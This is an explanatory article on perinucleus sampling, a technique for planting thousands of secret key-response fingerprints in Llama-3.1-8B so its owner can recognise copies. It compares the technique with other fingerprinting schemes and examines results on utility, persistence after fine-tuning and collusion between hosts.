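# Perinucleus sampling: embedding thousands of fingerprints in a large language model

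## What is a model fingerprint, and why would an owner want thousands of them?

Perinucleus sampling is a technique for marking a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, so that its maker can recognise copies of it later. The maker trains the model to give uncommon but sensible responses to a secret list of ordinary-looking prompts. Each prompt, called a key, and its learned response together make up a fingerprint. Other models seldom give those responses, so a service that gives many of them is probably running the marked model. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues introduced the technique in February 2025 in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, which became a spotlight paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS that year. They put 24,576 fingerprints into Llama-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model that Meta offers for download.

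### How an owner checks a suspect service

Given some text, a language model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, where a token is a word or piece of a word. The software then picks a token (either the most likely one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities), adds it to the text and repeats. Nearly all the probability goes to "Paris" after "The capital of France is", while dozens of tokens share it after "For breakfast I like". The model computes these probabilities using internal numbers called weights.

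Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new examples. Each step adjusts the weights slightly to make the example's answer more probable. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on medical dialogues. An owner plants a fingerprint the same way, using keys and secret responses as the examples.

Some companies keep a model's weights on their own servers and let customers send text in and get text back through an API, a programming interface. Others publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and alter the model. In *OML: Open, Monetizable, and Loyal AI*, Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024) explain that customers of a closed API cannot tell whether the company has filtered their input or swapped the model, and that an owner who publishes weights cannot control their use or charge for it effectively.

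Fingerprinting deals with the case where somebody, called the model host, takes published weights, perhaps fine-tunes them, and sells access through an API. Licences often restrict what hosts may do. Meta's Llama licence, for example, gives no rights to a licensee with more than 700 million monthly users unless Meta expressly grants them. Cheng and colleagues point out that Meta can enforce such a term only if it can tell which services run a derivative of Llama. But the owner can see only the text that a suspect service produces.

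The owner queries the API as a customer would, sending some of its secret keys and counting how many replies match the recorded responses. If enough match, the owner declares that the service runs a copy or descendant of its model. The key-response pairs must stay secret, because a host who knew all of them could block those prompts or replies without affecting ordinary use.

Fingerprints are easy to confuse with text watermarks, which mark what a model writes rather than the model itself. In one common watermark design, a secret rule splits the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the software makes the model favour green tokens so that a detector can later identify text with unusually many of them. This helps determine whether a machine wrote a given passage. Fingerprinting
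 addresses a
 different question, which Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, phrase as "is this model fine-tuned from my model?" Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification*, use the terms differently. They reserve "fingerprinting" for methods that leave the model untouched, and classify planted pairs as watermarking.

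### Planted pairs

Two schemes from 2024 set the pattern that perinucleus sampling inherits, and they had different worries.

Xu and colleagues wanted fingerprints that would survive fine-tuning, since further training had easily erased the short triggers of a few odd tokens planted in earlier attempts. Their keys are long scrambles of classical Chinese, Pokémon names in Japanese and arbitrary tokens from the model's vocabulary, followed in the simplest version by the word "FINGERPRINT". They used ten keys, all with the same response, the Japanese word for hedgehog. Planting them took at most 60 training examples and, for a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, less than a minute on one graphics processor. The fingerprints survived fine-tuning on other data across 11 models. Xu and colleagues stopped at ten to keep the method light, but noted that others could use more as insurance against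 erasure. Because all ten keys share one response, a host who sees one pair can block all ten by filtering out that response.

At Microsoft, Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024) were more concerned with false claims in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*. A cheat could query somebody else's model, pick out a few odd exchanges and claim that these were secret fingerprints all along. Chain & Hash prevents this by not letting the claimant choose the responses. The owner writes ten questions, either strings of ten random tokens or natural but rare questions, and prepares a list of 256 short replies such as "Sure" or "Without a doubt". For each question, the owner feeds the question, the other nine questions and the reply list into a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text.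 The last byte of that number selects the reply. Changing one question therefore changes the replies to all ten.

The ownership test passes if at least two of the ten replies match. If an unmarked model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of answering each question correctly, the cautious figure that Russinovich and colleagues adopt from their measurements, it will pass by chance in about 4.5 of every 100,000 tests. They also put the odds that a forger guesses all ten replies at 1 in 256 to the tenth power. This somewhat overstates the scheme's security, because a forger needs only two matches. A forger who starts from questions that the model already answers with phrases on the list would get two matches by luck in roughly one set of questions out of 1,500, and hashing another set takes almost no computation.

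Later work on planted pairs deals with larger numbers of pairs or copies. Perinucleus sampling puts many pairs into one copy of a model. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce the training needed to mark many copies. It trains a generator that takes a description of a key and its response and produces, in a single pass, the small change to the weights that plants the pair. The owner then needs no new training run for each licensee, and Chen and colleagues imagine hundreds or thousands of licensees.

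Planting any fingerprint pair requires the owner to alter the model, which may make it worse. Planted pairs also can't identify a copy that somebody has already downloaded without them.

### Marks that a model already has

An owner can avoid both problems by looking for traits that an unaltered model already has and that its descendants inherit. Comparing weights, the most direct method, works badly because heavy fine-tuning can move a descendant farther from the original than an unrelated model is. When Xu and colleagues measured distances from Llama 2, Llemma, a mathematics model fine-tuned from Llama 2, was farther away (189 on their scale) than Amber, an unrelated model with the same architecture (145).

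Internal representations hold up better. *ATTNDIFF* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) feeds a model pairs of sentences that differ in a single word, such as "parallel lines never intersect" and "parallel lines always intersect", and records the change in its attention, which is how much it draws on each earlier token. With 60 such pairs, related models scored above 0.98 in similarity and unrelated families below 0.22. But the method requires the suspect model's weights, which an auditor or a court might get but an owner with only API access will not.

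Other designs use only the model's answers. Wu and colleagues search for text that, when added to a multiple-choice question, makes the owner's model choose an answer it would otherwise almost never give. Descendants of that model tend to switch to the same answer, while unrelated models usually don't. Averaged over four model families, a descendant outscored an unrelated model 98.6 per cent of the time. In *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tune prompts until the model is slightly more likely to output one of two random tokens than the other, then check whether the same token is more likely in a suspect model. Their method identified most of about 700 fine-tuned or compressed variants of five models, with almost no false alarms.

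These are good results, and they require no change to the model. But Chen and colleagues object that anyone with API access can derive such a fingerprint and claim the model, because the fingerprint doesn't depend on a secret. Also, if an owner gives the same unaltered model to fifty hosts, all fifty copies have the same traits, so testing for those traits can't reveal which host leaked the model.

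### Patterns spread over many answers

Some recent methods plant a mark without using fixed pairs. In *The Shape of Ownership*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a model to follow secret templates in its concluding sentences whenever a question falls in a chosen field, such as medical diagnosis. The templates set the relations between the parts of a sentence, but the wording varies. To check a suspect model, the owner asks it 100 ordinary questions from the field and claims it if more than 22 conclusions fit a template, a threshold that keeps the calculated rate of false claims to one in a thousand. Sun and colleagues detected the mark in all 57 combinations of model and test condition, and could still detect it after distillation, in which they trained a second model on the marked model's answers. Their method builds on work by Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), who trained a model to produce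 a red-and-green watermark on only one topic.

This mark has an advantage over planted pairs because a host has no single prompt to find and block. But one answer is weak evidence, so each check takes many queries. The mark also affects everything the model concludes in that field, while a planted pair should affect only one prompt.

### The case for thousands

Nasery and colleagues use only planted pairs and argue that owners need far more of them than anyone had tried. They plant 24,576, about a hundred times as many as earlier schemes did. They give three reasons why an owner would want so many.

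Testing more pairs reduces errors. An unmarked model may produce one secret response by luck, and a marked model may lose some of its fingerprints when a host fine-tunes it. With many pairs, the owner can require a number of matches that an unmarked model is very unlikely to reach but a damaged copy will still reach. This reason alone does not justify thousands of fingerprints, because Chain & Hash already achieves a low error rate with ten questions, as long as the host has not damaged the fingerprints much.

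Leakage is a stronger reason to want many fingerprints. To convince a third party, an owner has to reveal the key and the response, and every host can then block that pair. Even a private check leaves the key in the host's logs. An owner should therefore treat each pair as single-use, and checking many services for years requires a large stock.

Finally, an owner may want to give each host's copy a different set of fingerprints, so that the owner can trace a leaked copy to the host who received it. Hosts can collude by comparing or combining their copies to get around the fingerprints. Resisting collusion takes even more fingerprints, because the owner has to spread them over the copies in overlapping sets.

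This third use is also the business plan of a startup, Sentient. Five of the perinucleus paper's seven authors list an affiliation with the company, and five, though not exactly the same five, also co-wrote *OML*, which Cheng (2025), in slides for a talk, calls "the research whitepaper for the Crypto-AI startup Sentient". Sentient wants owners to publish models that people can run for themselves but still have to pay for. Under its protocol, as Cheng and colleagues describe it, a host posts collateral and promises to request permission for every query that it serves to the public. "Provers" pose as ordinary users and send the host secret keys. If a reply shows the fingerprint and the host never requested permission for that query, the host can lose its collateral. Each copy of the model has its own set of pairs, so the fingerprint identifies which host's copy produced the reply.

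Such a scheme uses up fingerprints quickly because it has many hosts and many provers, and each check exposes a key. A laboratory that publishes one model and expects one licence dispute could manage with a few dozen pairs, so it is fair to read the demand for thousands in light of the scheme. The measurements can be judged on their own merits, but Sentient has a commercial interest in good results.

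### Six criteria that pull against each other

Xu and colleagues had drawn up six requirements for a fingerprint and Russinovich and colleagues five. Neither list asked how many fingerprints a model can hold. Nasery and colleagues set out their own six:

- **Uniqueness:** a model without the fingerprint seldom gives the response to the key.
- **In-distribution keys:** a host cannot tell the keys from the prompts of ordinary users.
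- **Harmlessness:** the marked model does its normal tasks as well as before.
- **Persistence:** the fingerprints survive when a host fine-tunes the model on other data.
- **Collusion resistance:** hosts who pool several marked copies cannot escape detection.
- **Scalability:** the owner can add a large number of fingerprints without hurting the model's usefulness.

Any one of these requirements is easy to meet if the others do not matter. The simplest design uses strings of random words or tokens as keys, paired with random responses. These fingerprints are highly distinctive, since another model is very unlikely to produce the same response. The keys are also far from anything users type, so training on them disturbs normal behaviour relatively little. But a host can detect such gibberish by measuring how improbable each incoming prompt is, and can refuse the most improbable ones while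 hardly affecting real customers. Russinovich and colleagues acknowledge that their own random questions have this weakness, and offer natural questions for cases where filtering is a danger.

Natural English keys get past the filter, but pairing them with random responses harms the model's other answers. The model already gives high probability to the likely continuations of an ordinary sentence, and the owner is training it to put nearly all its probability on a token that had almost none. The weights that process this sentence also process thousands of similar ones, so the change affects those too, and the damage grows with each added pair. With ten pairs, an owner might never notice. Russinovich and colleagues found the model's benchmark results intact at that number, though they also added ordinary examples to the training to protect it. With thousands of pairs, Nasery and colleagues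 found that this design hurts the model. Chain & Hash with natural questions is close to this design. *EverTracer* (2025), a later fingerprinting paper, describes the scheme as in effect "assigning a random answer token to each natural-language question".

Making a fingerprint persist also makes it harder to keep harmless, because the obvious way to make it last is to train it in harder, which moves the weights further. Perinucleus sampling addresses the conflict between uniqueness and harmlessness. An improbable response identifies the model well but takes a lot of training to teach, while a probable one takes almost none but doesn't distinguish the model, because other models would give it too. Nasery and colleagues look for responses in between, at the edge of what the model is already likely to produce.

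## How does perinucleus sampling choose a fingerprint and put it into the model?

Nasery and colleagues write the keys first, then choose a response for each one, and finally train the model on the pairs.

### Writing the keys

To make a key, the owner picks a common English word and has Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the version of the model that Meta trained to follow instructions, write a sentence from it. Using a different word each time keeps the model from repeating the same few sentences. In the main experiments a key has 16 tokens, so it may stop mid-sentence, and the response is then just the next word.

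The model generates text at a temperature of 0.5. Temperature controls how strongly the random choice of each token favours likely tokens. At temperature T, the software raises every next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities, so a token that was 2.5 times as likely as another becomes 6.25 times as likely, and the text is fluent and rather predictable. At a temperature of 1,000, all tokens become almost equally likely and the text is gibberish.

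Nasery and colleagues tried temperatures across that whole range. For each one, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 keys with random response tokens and measured the model's utility, its performance on ordinary tasks, by its OpenLLM score, an average over six benchmarks. They also measured the keys' log-perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability.

Keys made of random tokens hurt the model least, fluent English keys hurt it more, and half-garbled keys, which fall between the two, hurt it most. Nasery and colleagues chose fluent English because a host can filter out random strings. But fluent keys paired with random responses still reduced the model's utility considerably, so they had to change the responses too.

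### Choosing the response

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced nucleus sampling, a way of generating text that excludes unlikely tokens by drawing each token only from a set called the nucleus. The nucleus is the smallest set of most likely next tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold. It may hold a single token where the next word is obvious and dozens where it is not.

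Perinucleus sampling picks a token from just outside the nucleus. It has two settings, a threshold t and a width k, which Nasery and colleagues set to 0.8 and 3. The owner feeds the key to the unmarked base model, ranks all possible next tokens by probability, and finds the nucleus for t. The owner then picks the response from the k tokens ranked just below the nucleus, each with an equal chance.

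Suppose the six most likely tokens after a key have probabilities of 0.50, 0.20, 0.12, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.03, and all other tokens share the remaining 0.05.

| Rank | Probability | Running total | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | nucleus |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.70 | nucleus |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.82 | nucleus |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.88 | possible response |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.92 | possible response |
| 6 | 0.03 | 0.95 | possible response |
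| all others | 0.05 | 1.00 | outside the window |

The third token brings the total probability above 0.8, so the nucleus is the top three tokens. The owner draws the response from the tokens ranked fourth, fifth and sixth. An unmarked copy of this model would never give that response if its host used nucleus sampling with the same threshold, or always chose the most likely token.

Nasery and colleagues illustrate the idea with the question "What is the official language of Germany?" The base model usually answers "German", and the fingerprint response is "Deutsch". A user who asked this question would get an unusual but correct answer. The procedure doesn't guarantee correctness, because it uses only probabilities. Where a question has one right answer, the tokens just outside the nucleus may well be wrong.

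Nasery and colleagues describe the draw slightly inconsistently. In their text, the owner picks from the next k tokens, but in the pseudocode the owner draws an offset "between 1 and k+1". If that range includes both ends, k = 3 gives four candidates instead of three. The most likely explanation is that the pseudocode follows the convention of many random-number functions, which leave out the upper end of the range, so the two versions agree. A fourth candidate would make little practical difference.

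### Why an uncommon answer is easier to teach than a random one

Nasery and colleagues hypothesise that random responses damage the model because it has to change so much to produce them. A language model computes a score for every token, and a token's probability is proportional to e raised to its score. In the toy case, for the token at 0.04 to overtake the one at 0.50, its score has to rise by ln(0.50/0.04), or about 2.5, relative to the other token's.

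A random token's score would have to rise much further. Llama-3.1's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so if the leftover 0.05 were spread evenly, each of the others would have a probability of about 4 in 10 million, and its score would need to rise by about 14. A training step pushes both tokens' scores up almost equally hard, because the push on a score is 1 minus the token's current probability, which is 0.96 for the first token and almost exactly 1 for the random one.

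A fingerprint's effect on the model's answers to similar questions probably matters too. If training on the German question makes the model slightly more likely to say "Deutsch" in answer to a similar question, its answers will still make sense, whereas a random token would spoil them.

A rise in score only roughly indicates how far the weights have to move. Nasery and colleagues got better evidence by varying t and k. With k fixed at 3, the OpenLLM score stayed fairly flat as t rose, then dropped sharply after t = 0.9, which fits the hypothesis. In the toy case, a threshold of 0.95 would put all six listed tokens inside the nucleus and leave only the tail to draw from, so the response would be close to a random token.

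Very low thresholds don't harm the model, but they are useless for fingerprinting. At t = 0 the nucleus is empty and the candidates are the model's three most likely answers, so a third of the secret responses would be ones the model would give without fingerprinting. The chosen threshold, 0.8, is slightly below the point where utility falls.

It also guarantees that the base model gave every response a probability below 0.2, since the tokens outside the nucleus add up to no more than that. Three candidates share at most 0.2, so for any key a random draw among them has an expected probability of at most 0.067. Nasery and colleagues measured an average of 0.014 over all their fingerprints, well below the toy case's 0.043. Many keys probably have many plausible next words, so the nucleus holds many tokens and even those near its edge each have a low probability.

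Widening the window has a similar drawback to raising the threshold, because it lets in less likely tokens. Nasery and colleagues fixed t at 0.8 and tried widths from 1 to 10,000. A figure caption puts the start of the sharp drop just past k = 10, but according to the text, values below 100 do not cause a large loss. A width of 3 is cautious by either description.

But a narrow window makes the response easier to guess. At k = 1 there is no randomness, so anyone who has the base model and guesses a key can work out the response. A wider window also lowers the false positive rate, the chance that the owner claims a model that does not carry the fingerprints. Nasery and colleagues gave up some of this protection on each pair by choosing k = 3, when k = 10 would apparently have done no harm.

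The main experiments use single-token responses. For longer responses, only the first token comes from perinucleus sampling. The base model then continues from the key and that token, choosing the most likely next token each time in the pseudocode. Training on these later tokens should change the model little, since it would have written them anyway after that first token. They also add little evidence of ownership, because an unmarked copy that happened to produce the first token would probably produce the rest.

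### Training the pairs into the model

The training minimises the cross-entropy loss, a standard measure of how improbable the model finds the desired answers. Write θ for the model's weights, xᵢ for the i-th key and yᵢ for its response. The loss is the sum over all pairs:

L(θ) = −Σ ln p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ)

A response with a probability of 0.04 adds 3.2 to this sum, while one with a probability of 0.9 adds only 0.1. Nasery and colleagues minimise the loss with Adam, a common algorithm that scales the step for each weight separately. They compute each update from all the pairs at once and stop training early.

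This training alone would teach the model the responses but could also change it a lot in the process. Nasery and colleagues therefore add two regularisers, which limit how much the model changes. They also apply them to the comparison designs, so that differences in the results come from the fingerprints and not from the regularisers.

One restraint is to average the weights with those of the base model after every step. If θ₀ stands for the base weights, η for the learning rate (the size of a step) and ∇L for the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, then one step is:

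θ_new = 0.25 × (θ − η∇L(θ)) + 0.75 × θ₀

After each update, the weights move three quarters of the way back to the base model. This limits the training without undoing it. If every update is the same, u, the weights are 0.25u from the base after one step, 0.25(0.25u + u) = 0.3125u after two, and then about 0.328u and 0.332u. The distance d settles where d = 0.25(d + u), which gives d = u/3. However long the training runs, the weights never get farther from the base than a third of a single update.

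In practice, updates shrink as the model learns the pairs, and the model settles where the fingerprint updates balance the pull towards the base. A higher learning rate makes each update larger, so the model settles farther from the base, and an owner has to tune the learning rate and the averaging together.

Nasery and colleagues point out that averaging amounts to penalising the squared distance from the base weights. To see this, add a penalty to the loss and minimise

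L(θ) + (c/2) × ‖θ − θ₀‖²

by gradient descent, with steps a quarter of the usual size. Each step is then

θ_new = θ − 0.25η∇L(θ) − 0.25ηc(θ − θ₀)

The averaging formula rearranges to the same expression with 0.75 in place of 0.25ηc, so the two match when c = 3/η. Learning rates are tiny, so this is a very strong penalty. The match is exact only for plain gradient descent. The actual runs used Adam, which rescales the gradient but not the pull from averaging, so the equivalence there is approximate.

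Because the averaging is this strong, it is also important to use all the pairs in each update. Each step keeps only a quarter of the displacement from earlier steps, so after five steps about a thousandth of an update's direct effect remains. If the owner trained on small batches, the model would mostly lose the pairs from each batch within a few updates.

The other restraint is data mixing. A quarter of the training data is ordinary text that the base model generated, so 1,024 fingerprints would be mixed with about 340 such passages. The fingerprinted model learns to keep writing as the base model did. Text from another source would also limit changes to the model to some extent, but it would teach the model that source's habits.

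When the added text is sampled from the model itself, the gradient of its loss is zero on average as long as the model hasn't changed. The text therefore has no systematic effect on training at the start, and counteracts changes only when the model's predictions drift. Averaging, by contrast, limits every change to the weights, including changes that would not affect ordinary text.

### Two costlier variants

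Nasery and colleagues also describe two additions that take more computation, one meant mainly to make fingerprints last and the other to increase the model's capacity to hold them.

In a variant called meta-learning, the owner simulates how a host might later fine-tune the model. During training, the software fine-tunes a temporary version of the marked model on unrelated data, checks how well the fingerprints survive, and adjusts the real model so that they survive better. This trains for persistence directly, whereas the ordinary loss only measures whether the model gives the responses now. The simulation adds computation to every round of training, and the owner has to guess what sort of data a host will use.

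In the other variant, the owner adds parameters by widening the model's feed-forward layers, which process each token's internal representation separately. This gives the model extra capacity for storing fingerprints, but everyone who runs it afterwards has to run a slightly larger model. If the unmarked original is public, a host could also notice the unusual layer sizes.

### The published code

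Nasery and colleagues released their code in the repository SewoongLab/scalable-fingerprinting-of-llms. Its default settings for choosing fingerprints match the paper's, with a temperature of 0.5, keys of up to 16 tokens, t = 0.8 and k = 3. An owner can supply keys from a file instead of generating them, but must still name the model whose probabilities determine the responses. The software generates responses of up to 16 tokens and by default trains on only the first token.

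The documentation describes the width setting as "Start k outside the nucleus", which sounds more like the position where the search begins than the number of candidates. If the code worked that way and just took the k-th token, the response would not be random. Anyone relying on the random choice being secret should check the code first.

The training defaults differ more from the paper. Both regularisers are off, with the averaging strength and the share of ordinary text set to 0. The option that widens the feed-forward layers is also set to 0. An owner who runs the training script unchanged will get plain fine-tuning on 1,024 fingerprints, for 30 passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.00005. To follow the paper's recipe, the owner has to set the averaging strength to 0.75 and the share of ordinary text to 0.25. The default batch is also small, at eight examples per processor before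 the software combines batches, and would work poorly with averaging at every step.

Other defaults make the experiments easy to repeat but are unsafe for protecting a real model. The repository includes ready-made fingerprints for Llama-3.1-8B, and the training script uses a file of them by default. Anybody can download that file, so a host could block every pair in it. An owner needs new keys and also a secret random seed, the number that determines all the random choices. If the owner generates a new list but keeps the default seed, 42, someone with the same models and settings could run the same script and probably recover much of the list.

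## How many fingerprints can a model hold, and how many survive changes to its weights?

Nasery and colleagues ran their main experiments on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta has not trained to follow instructions. They planted between 16 and 24,576 fingerprints, each with a 16-token key and a one-token response. They compared perinucleus sampling with the two simpler designs that use random responses. The random-key baseline uses random strings as keys, and the English-key baseline uses natural sentences. They ran each main experiment three times, with new fingerprints each time, and averaged the results. The detailed results are in the February 2025 version of their paper.

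The paper measures utility by the OpenLLM score, which covers six benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions), ARC (school science), GSM8K (arithmetic word problems), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to).

To measure persistence, they fine-tuned the marked model for two passes over Alpaca, a 2023 collection of about 52,000 instructions with answers, at a learning rate of 0.00001. They then gave the model each key and checked whether its most likely next token was still the secret response.

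### Utility with up to 24,576 fingerprints

Utility drops significantly once a model carries more than 256 fingerprints from the English-key baseline, while Nasery and colleagues found no significant drop with 24,576 perinucleus fingerprints. The random-key baseline also scales well, but a host can filter out its keys.

The experiment stopped at 24,576 fingerprints without finding a limit. Storage space is unlikely to be the constraint. Picking one token out of Llama's 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so all 24,576 responses come to roughly 50 kilobytes, while the model's weights fill about 16 gigabytes. Recognising the keys takes more space, but the English-key baseline ran into problems with about a hundredth as many responses of the same size. The damage that each key-response pair does to the model's other answers therefore seems to matter much more than storage.

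The average score hides differences between benchmarks. In the separate plots, the MMLU scores of all three designs stay within about 1.5 percentage points of each other, however many fingerprints the model carries, while the GSM8K scores range over about 20 points. GSM8K is also the only one of the six benchmarks that normally requires the model to write out a solution. The others usually test which of a few given answers the model rates most probable. Thousands of unusual next words might affect free writing more than multiple choice, so an owner who offers a model for writing or calculation should test those uses separately.

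The comparison with earlier schemes is limited because the baselines copy only how those schemes choose their key-response pairs. Chain & Hash, for example, takes its responses from a list of short replies such as "Sure", which a model is probably more likely to produce than a random token. Instructional Fingerprinting gives all its keys the same response, which should be easier to learn than a different one for each key. For the idea behind perinucleus sampling, the important result is that English keys with random responses scale badly. But the experiment doesn't show how many Chain & Hash fingerprints a model could hold.

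Within those limits, Nasery and colleagues treated the baselines fairly. They tuned the learning rate and the two regularisers separately for each design, using 1,024 fingerprints, and kept the settings that scored best on tinyBenchmarks, a shortened set of standard tests. They did not tune any design for persistence, an omission that matters a great deal.

### The settings that help utility hurt persistence

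Nasery and colleagues also planted 1,024 fingerprints with and without the regularisers, which keep the marked model close to the base model. They separately tested the variant that simulates a host's fine-tuning during training.

| Fingerprints | Training | OpenLLM score | Persistence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English keys, random responses | No regularisers | 43.5 | 39.8 |
| English keys, random responses | Both regularisers | 55.8 | 8.9 |
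| Perinucleus | No regularisers | 58.0 | 97.1 |
| Perinucleus | Both regularisers | 61.1 | 77 |
| Perinucleus | Simulated fine-tuning | 58.7 | 99.3 |

Without regularisers, switching from random to perinucleus responses raises the OpenLLM score by 14.5 points and persistence by 57.3 points. The regularisers also raise the score, but they make the fingerprints much easier to erase. They add 3.1 points to the perinucleus model's score and lower its persistence by 20 points. With them, the English-key baseline scores 12.3 points higher but loses more than three quarters of the fingerprints that would otherwise survive.

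This is probably because the regularisers stop training from making the secret responses much more probable than the model's original answers. When the gap is small, a slight change in the weights can make the original answer the most probable again. Plain training produces a larger gap.

Two different models therefore achieved the best utility, 61.1, and the best persistence, 99.3 per cent. For the main experiments, Nasery and colleagues chose the settings with the highest utility, and the claim about 24,576 fingerprints comes from those settings. An owner who plants about a thousand fingerprints and cares mostly about keeping them could drop the regularisers and accept a utility score three points lower. Training without regularisers would presumably damage the model more if the owner planted many thousands.

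Simulated fine-tuning looks useful. It cut lost fingerprints from about 30 to about 7 against a baseline whose figures match those of the perinucleus model without regularisers. Utility also rose by 0.7 points, but that is small enough to be chance. Nasery and colleagues list no result for simulated fine-tuning combined with the regularisers, although the combination might give an owner most of the benefits of both.

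### How many fingerprints are left after fine-tuning

The marked model learns nearly all its fingerprints. Before any further training, it gave the right response to 99.2 per cent of its keys when it held 1,024 fingerprints and 99.3 per cent when it held 4,096. It loses some fingerprints after further training, and the losses grow with the number it holds.

After fine-tuning on Alpaca, 77 per cent of 1,024 fingerprints survived, or about 790. Nasery and colleagues report that over 60 per cent of 8,192 survived, or at least 4,900. Planting eight times as many fingerprints therefore left the owner with about six times as many working ones. However, one of their figure captions gives persistence at 8,192 as "close to 50%" for every model size they tested. That would be about 4,100 fingerprints, or five times as many as from 1,024. By either figure, planting more fingerprints leaves more working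 ones, but a smaller share survives.

Nasery and colleagues report no persistence results for 24,576 fingerprints. Their persistence plots stop at 8,192, so the result for 24,576 is only about the model's utility. This is easy to miss in the abstract of the NeurIPS version, where they give the 24,576 figure and then write that the inserted fingerprints persist after fine-tuning, without giving a percentage.

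Persistence fell from about 77 to 60 per cent when the number of fingerprints rose eightfold. If it kept falling at the same rate with each doubling, about 51 per cent of 24,576 fingerprints, or some 12,500, would survive. This is a rough guess, because it extrapolates from only two data points to three times the largest number tested.

Nasery and colleagues explain the growing losses by the same trade-off as before. The more pairs the model learns under the regularisers, the lower the average probability it gives to the secret responses, so more of them are close to being overtaken by other responses. Random responses start from a much lower probability, which would explain why the English-key baseline loses its fingerprints faster. Fingerprints with random keys survive fine-tuning better than those with English keys, probably because nothing in Alpaca resembles random keys, but not as well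 as perinucleus fingerprints.

The forgotten fingerprints had lower probabilities in the marked model than the surviving ones. In the base model, however, the two groups had similar key and response probabilities, so an owner can't easily pick durable pairs in advance. But the owner could measure each response's probability after planting the fingerprints, and save those with the highest probabilities for checking models that a host has probably fine-tuned.

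### Other models, borrowed responses and longer responses

Smaller models can hold thousands of fingerprints too. Nasery and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama models with one billion and three billion parameters and found a negligible loss of utility. Even the smallest kept close to half of its 8,192 fingerprints after fine-tuning. With 1,024 fingerprints, the smaller models kept a larger share than the 8B model did. This surprised the researchers, and they don't explain it.

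The results for other model families are weaker. With up to 8,192 fingerprints in Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, utility fell by about 5 per cent relative to the unmarked model. Nasery and colleagues call this drop low, but it would take a model from a score of 60 to 57, and three points is as much as the regularisers gained for the perinucleus model in the table above. The test measured only utility, not how many fingerprints a marked Gemma or Mistral model would keep. None of the models in the February 2025 version of the paper has more than nine billion parameters.

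An owner might want to save computation by letting a small model choose the responses for a larger one. Nasery and colleagues tried this by planting responses chosen by the 1B and 3B models in the 8B model, using 1,024 and 4,096 fingerprints. Utility stayed the same, but fewer fingerprints survived. The 8B model typically gave its own perinucleus responses a probability of about 0.6 per cent before training, and those borrowed from the 1B model only about 0.2 per cent. (These are geometric means, which a few high probabilities affect less, so they are lower than the ordinary average of 1.4 per cent.)

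Nasery and colleagues conclude that borrowing responses has the same effect as raising the threshold t, because the larger model has to learn less likely tokens. This is probably only part of the explanation. If a low starting probability made a fingerprint fragile, the fingerprints forgotten in the earlier test should have had clearly lower starting probabilities than those that survived, but they did not. Whatever the reason, an owner should choose the responses using the same model that will carry the fingerprints.

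Longer responses reduce utility only slightly if the model writes most of the response itself. Nasery and colleagues lengthened the responses from one token to 16 in models with 1,024 fingerprints. The perinucleus model's score fell much less than that of a model trained to answer English keys with unrelated English sentences. This fits their hypothesis about why random responses reduce utility.

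### More fine-tuning, and different data

Two passes through Alpaca are a fairly mild test. A host who adapts a base model for paying customers in 2026 may use far more data, then train the model further on people's preferences or by reinforcement learning. Nasery and colleagues varied the number of Alpaca examples from about 1,000 to 50,000, using models with 1,024 and 4,096 fingerprints. Persistence fell almost logarithmically, by roughly the same number of percentage points for each tenfold increase in data. If that pattern continued, a host would need far more data to erase most of the fingerprints, but it may not continue far beyond 50,000 examples.

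The kind of fine-tuning data also affects how many fingerprints survive. MathInstruct, a set of solved mathematics problems, is about four times the size of Alpaca, yet fine-tuning on it erased fewer fingerprints. It also erased fewer when Nasery and colleagues cut it to 50,000 examples. They suggest that mathematics problems are less like the fingerprint keys, which are everyday sentences, so training on them interferes less with the model's responses to the keys.

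*Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) reports the same pattern for a different kind of fingerprint, made from sentences that mix languages. The owner writes these fingerprints into the weights by knowledge editing, which changes particular associations in a model directly. In a model with nine billion parameters, 94.2 per cent of the fingerprints survived fine-tuning on MathInstruct and 88.1 per cent survived fine-tuning on Alpaca. The paper attributes the difference to narrow data changing fewer of the weights that hold the fingerprints. General instruction training is the greater threat, and it is also what a host would typically do first with a base model like the one in the main experiment.

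*Construction-Driven Injection* also tests planting fingerprints with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. This embedded only 49.2 per cent of the fingerprints, and the paper concludes that supervised fine-tuning doesn't give precise enough control over single tokens. That conclusion is too broad, because Nasery and colleagues also used supervised fine-tuning, and their model learned over 99 per cent of several thousand single-token responses.

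Other recent tests use harsher fine-tuning. In 2026, Chen and colleagues still fine-tuned base models on Alpaca, but made three passes over the data at twice the learning rate. Nearly all their marked models with three billion or seven billion parameters passed. They counted whole models, ten of each kind, so their result isn't comparable with the share of fingerprints that survive in one model.

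*From Construction to Injection* (2025) describes a tougher test, with three passes through 6,000 examples at the highest learning rate that kept training stable. For Llama this was 0.0004, 40 times the rate Nasery and colleagues used. Learning rates aren't strictly comparable across fine-tuning methods, and the test used far fewer examples than theirs. But a host who wants to remove fingerprints has good reason to use the highest rate that keeps training stable, and the perinucleus experiments don't show whether the fingerprints would survive it.

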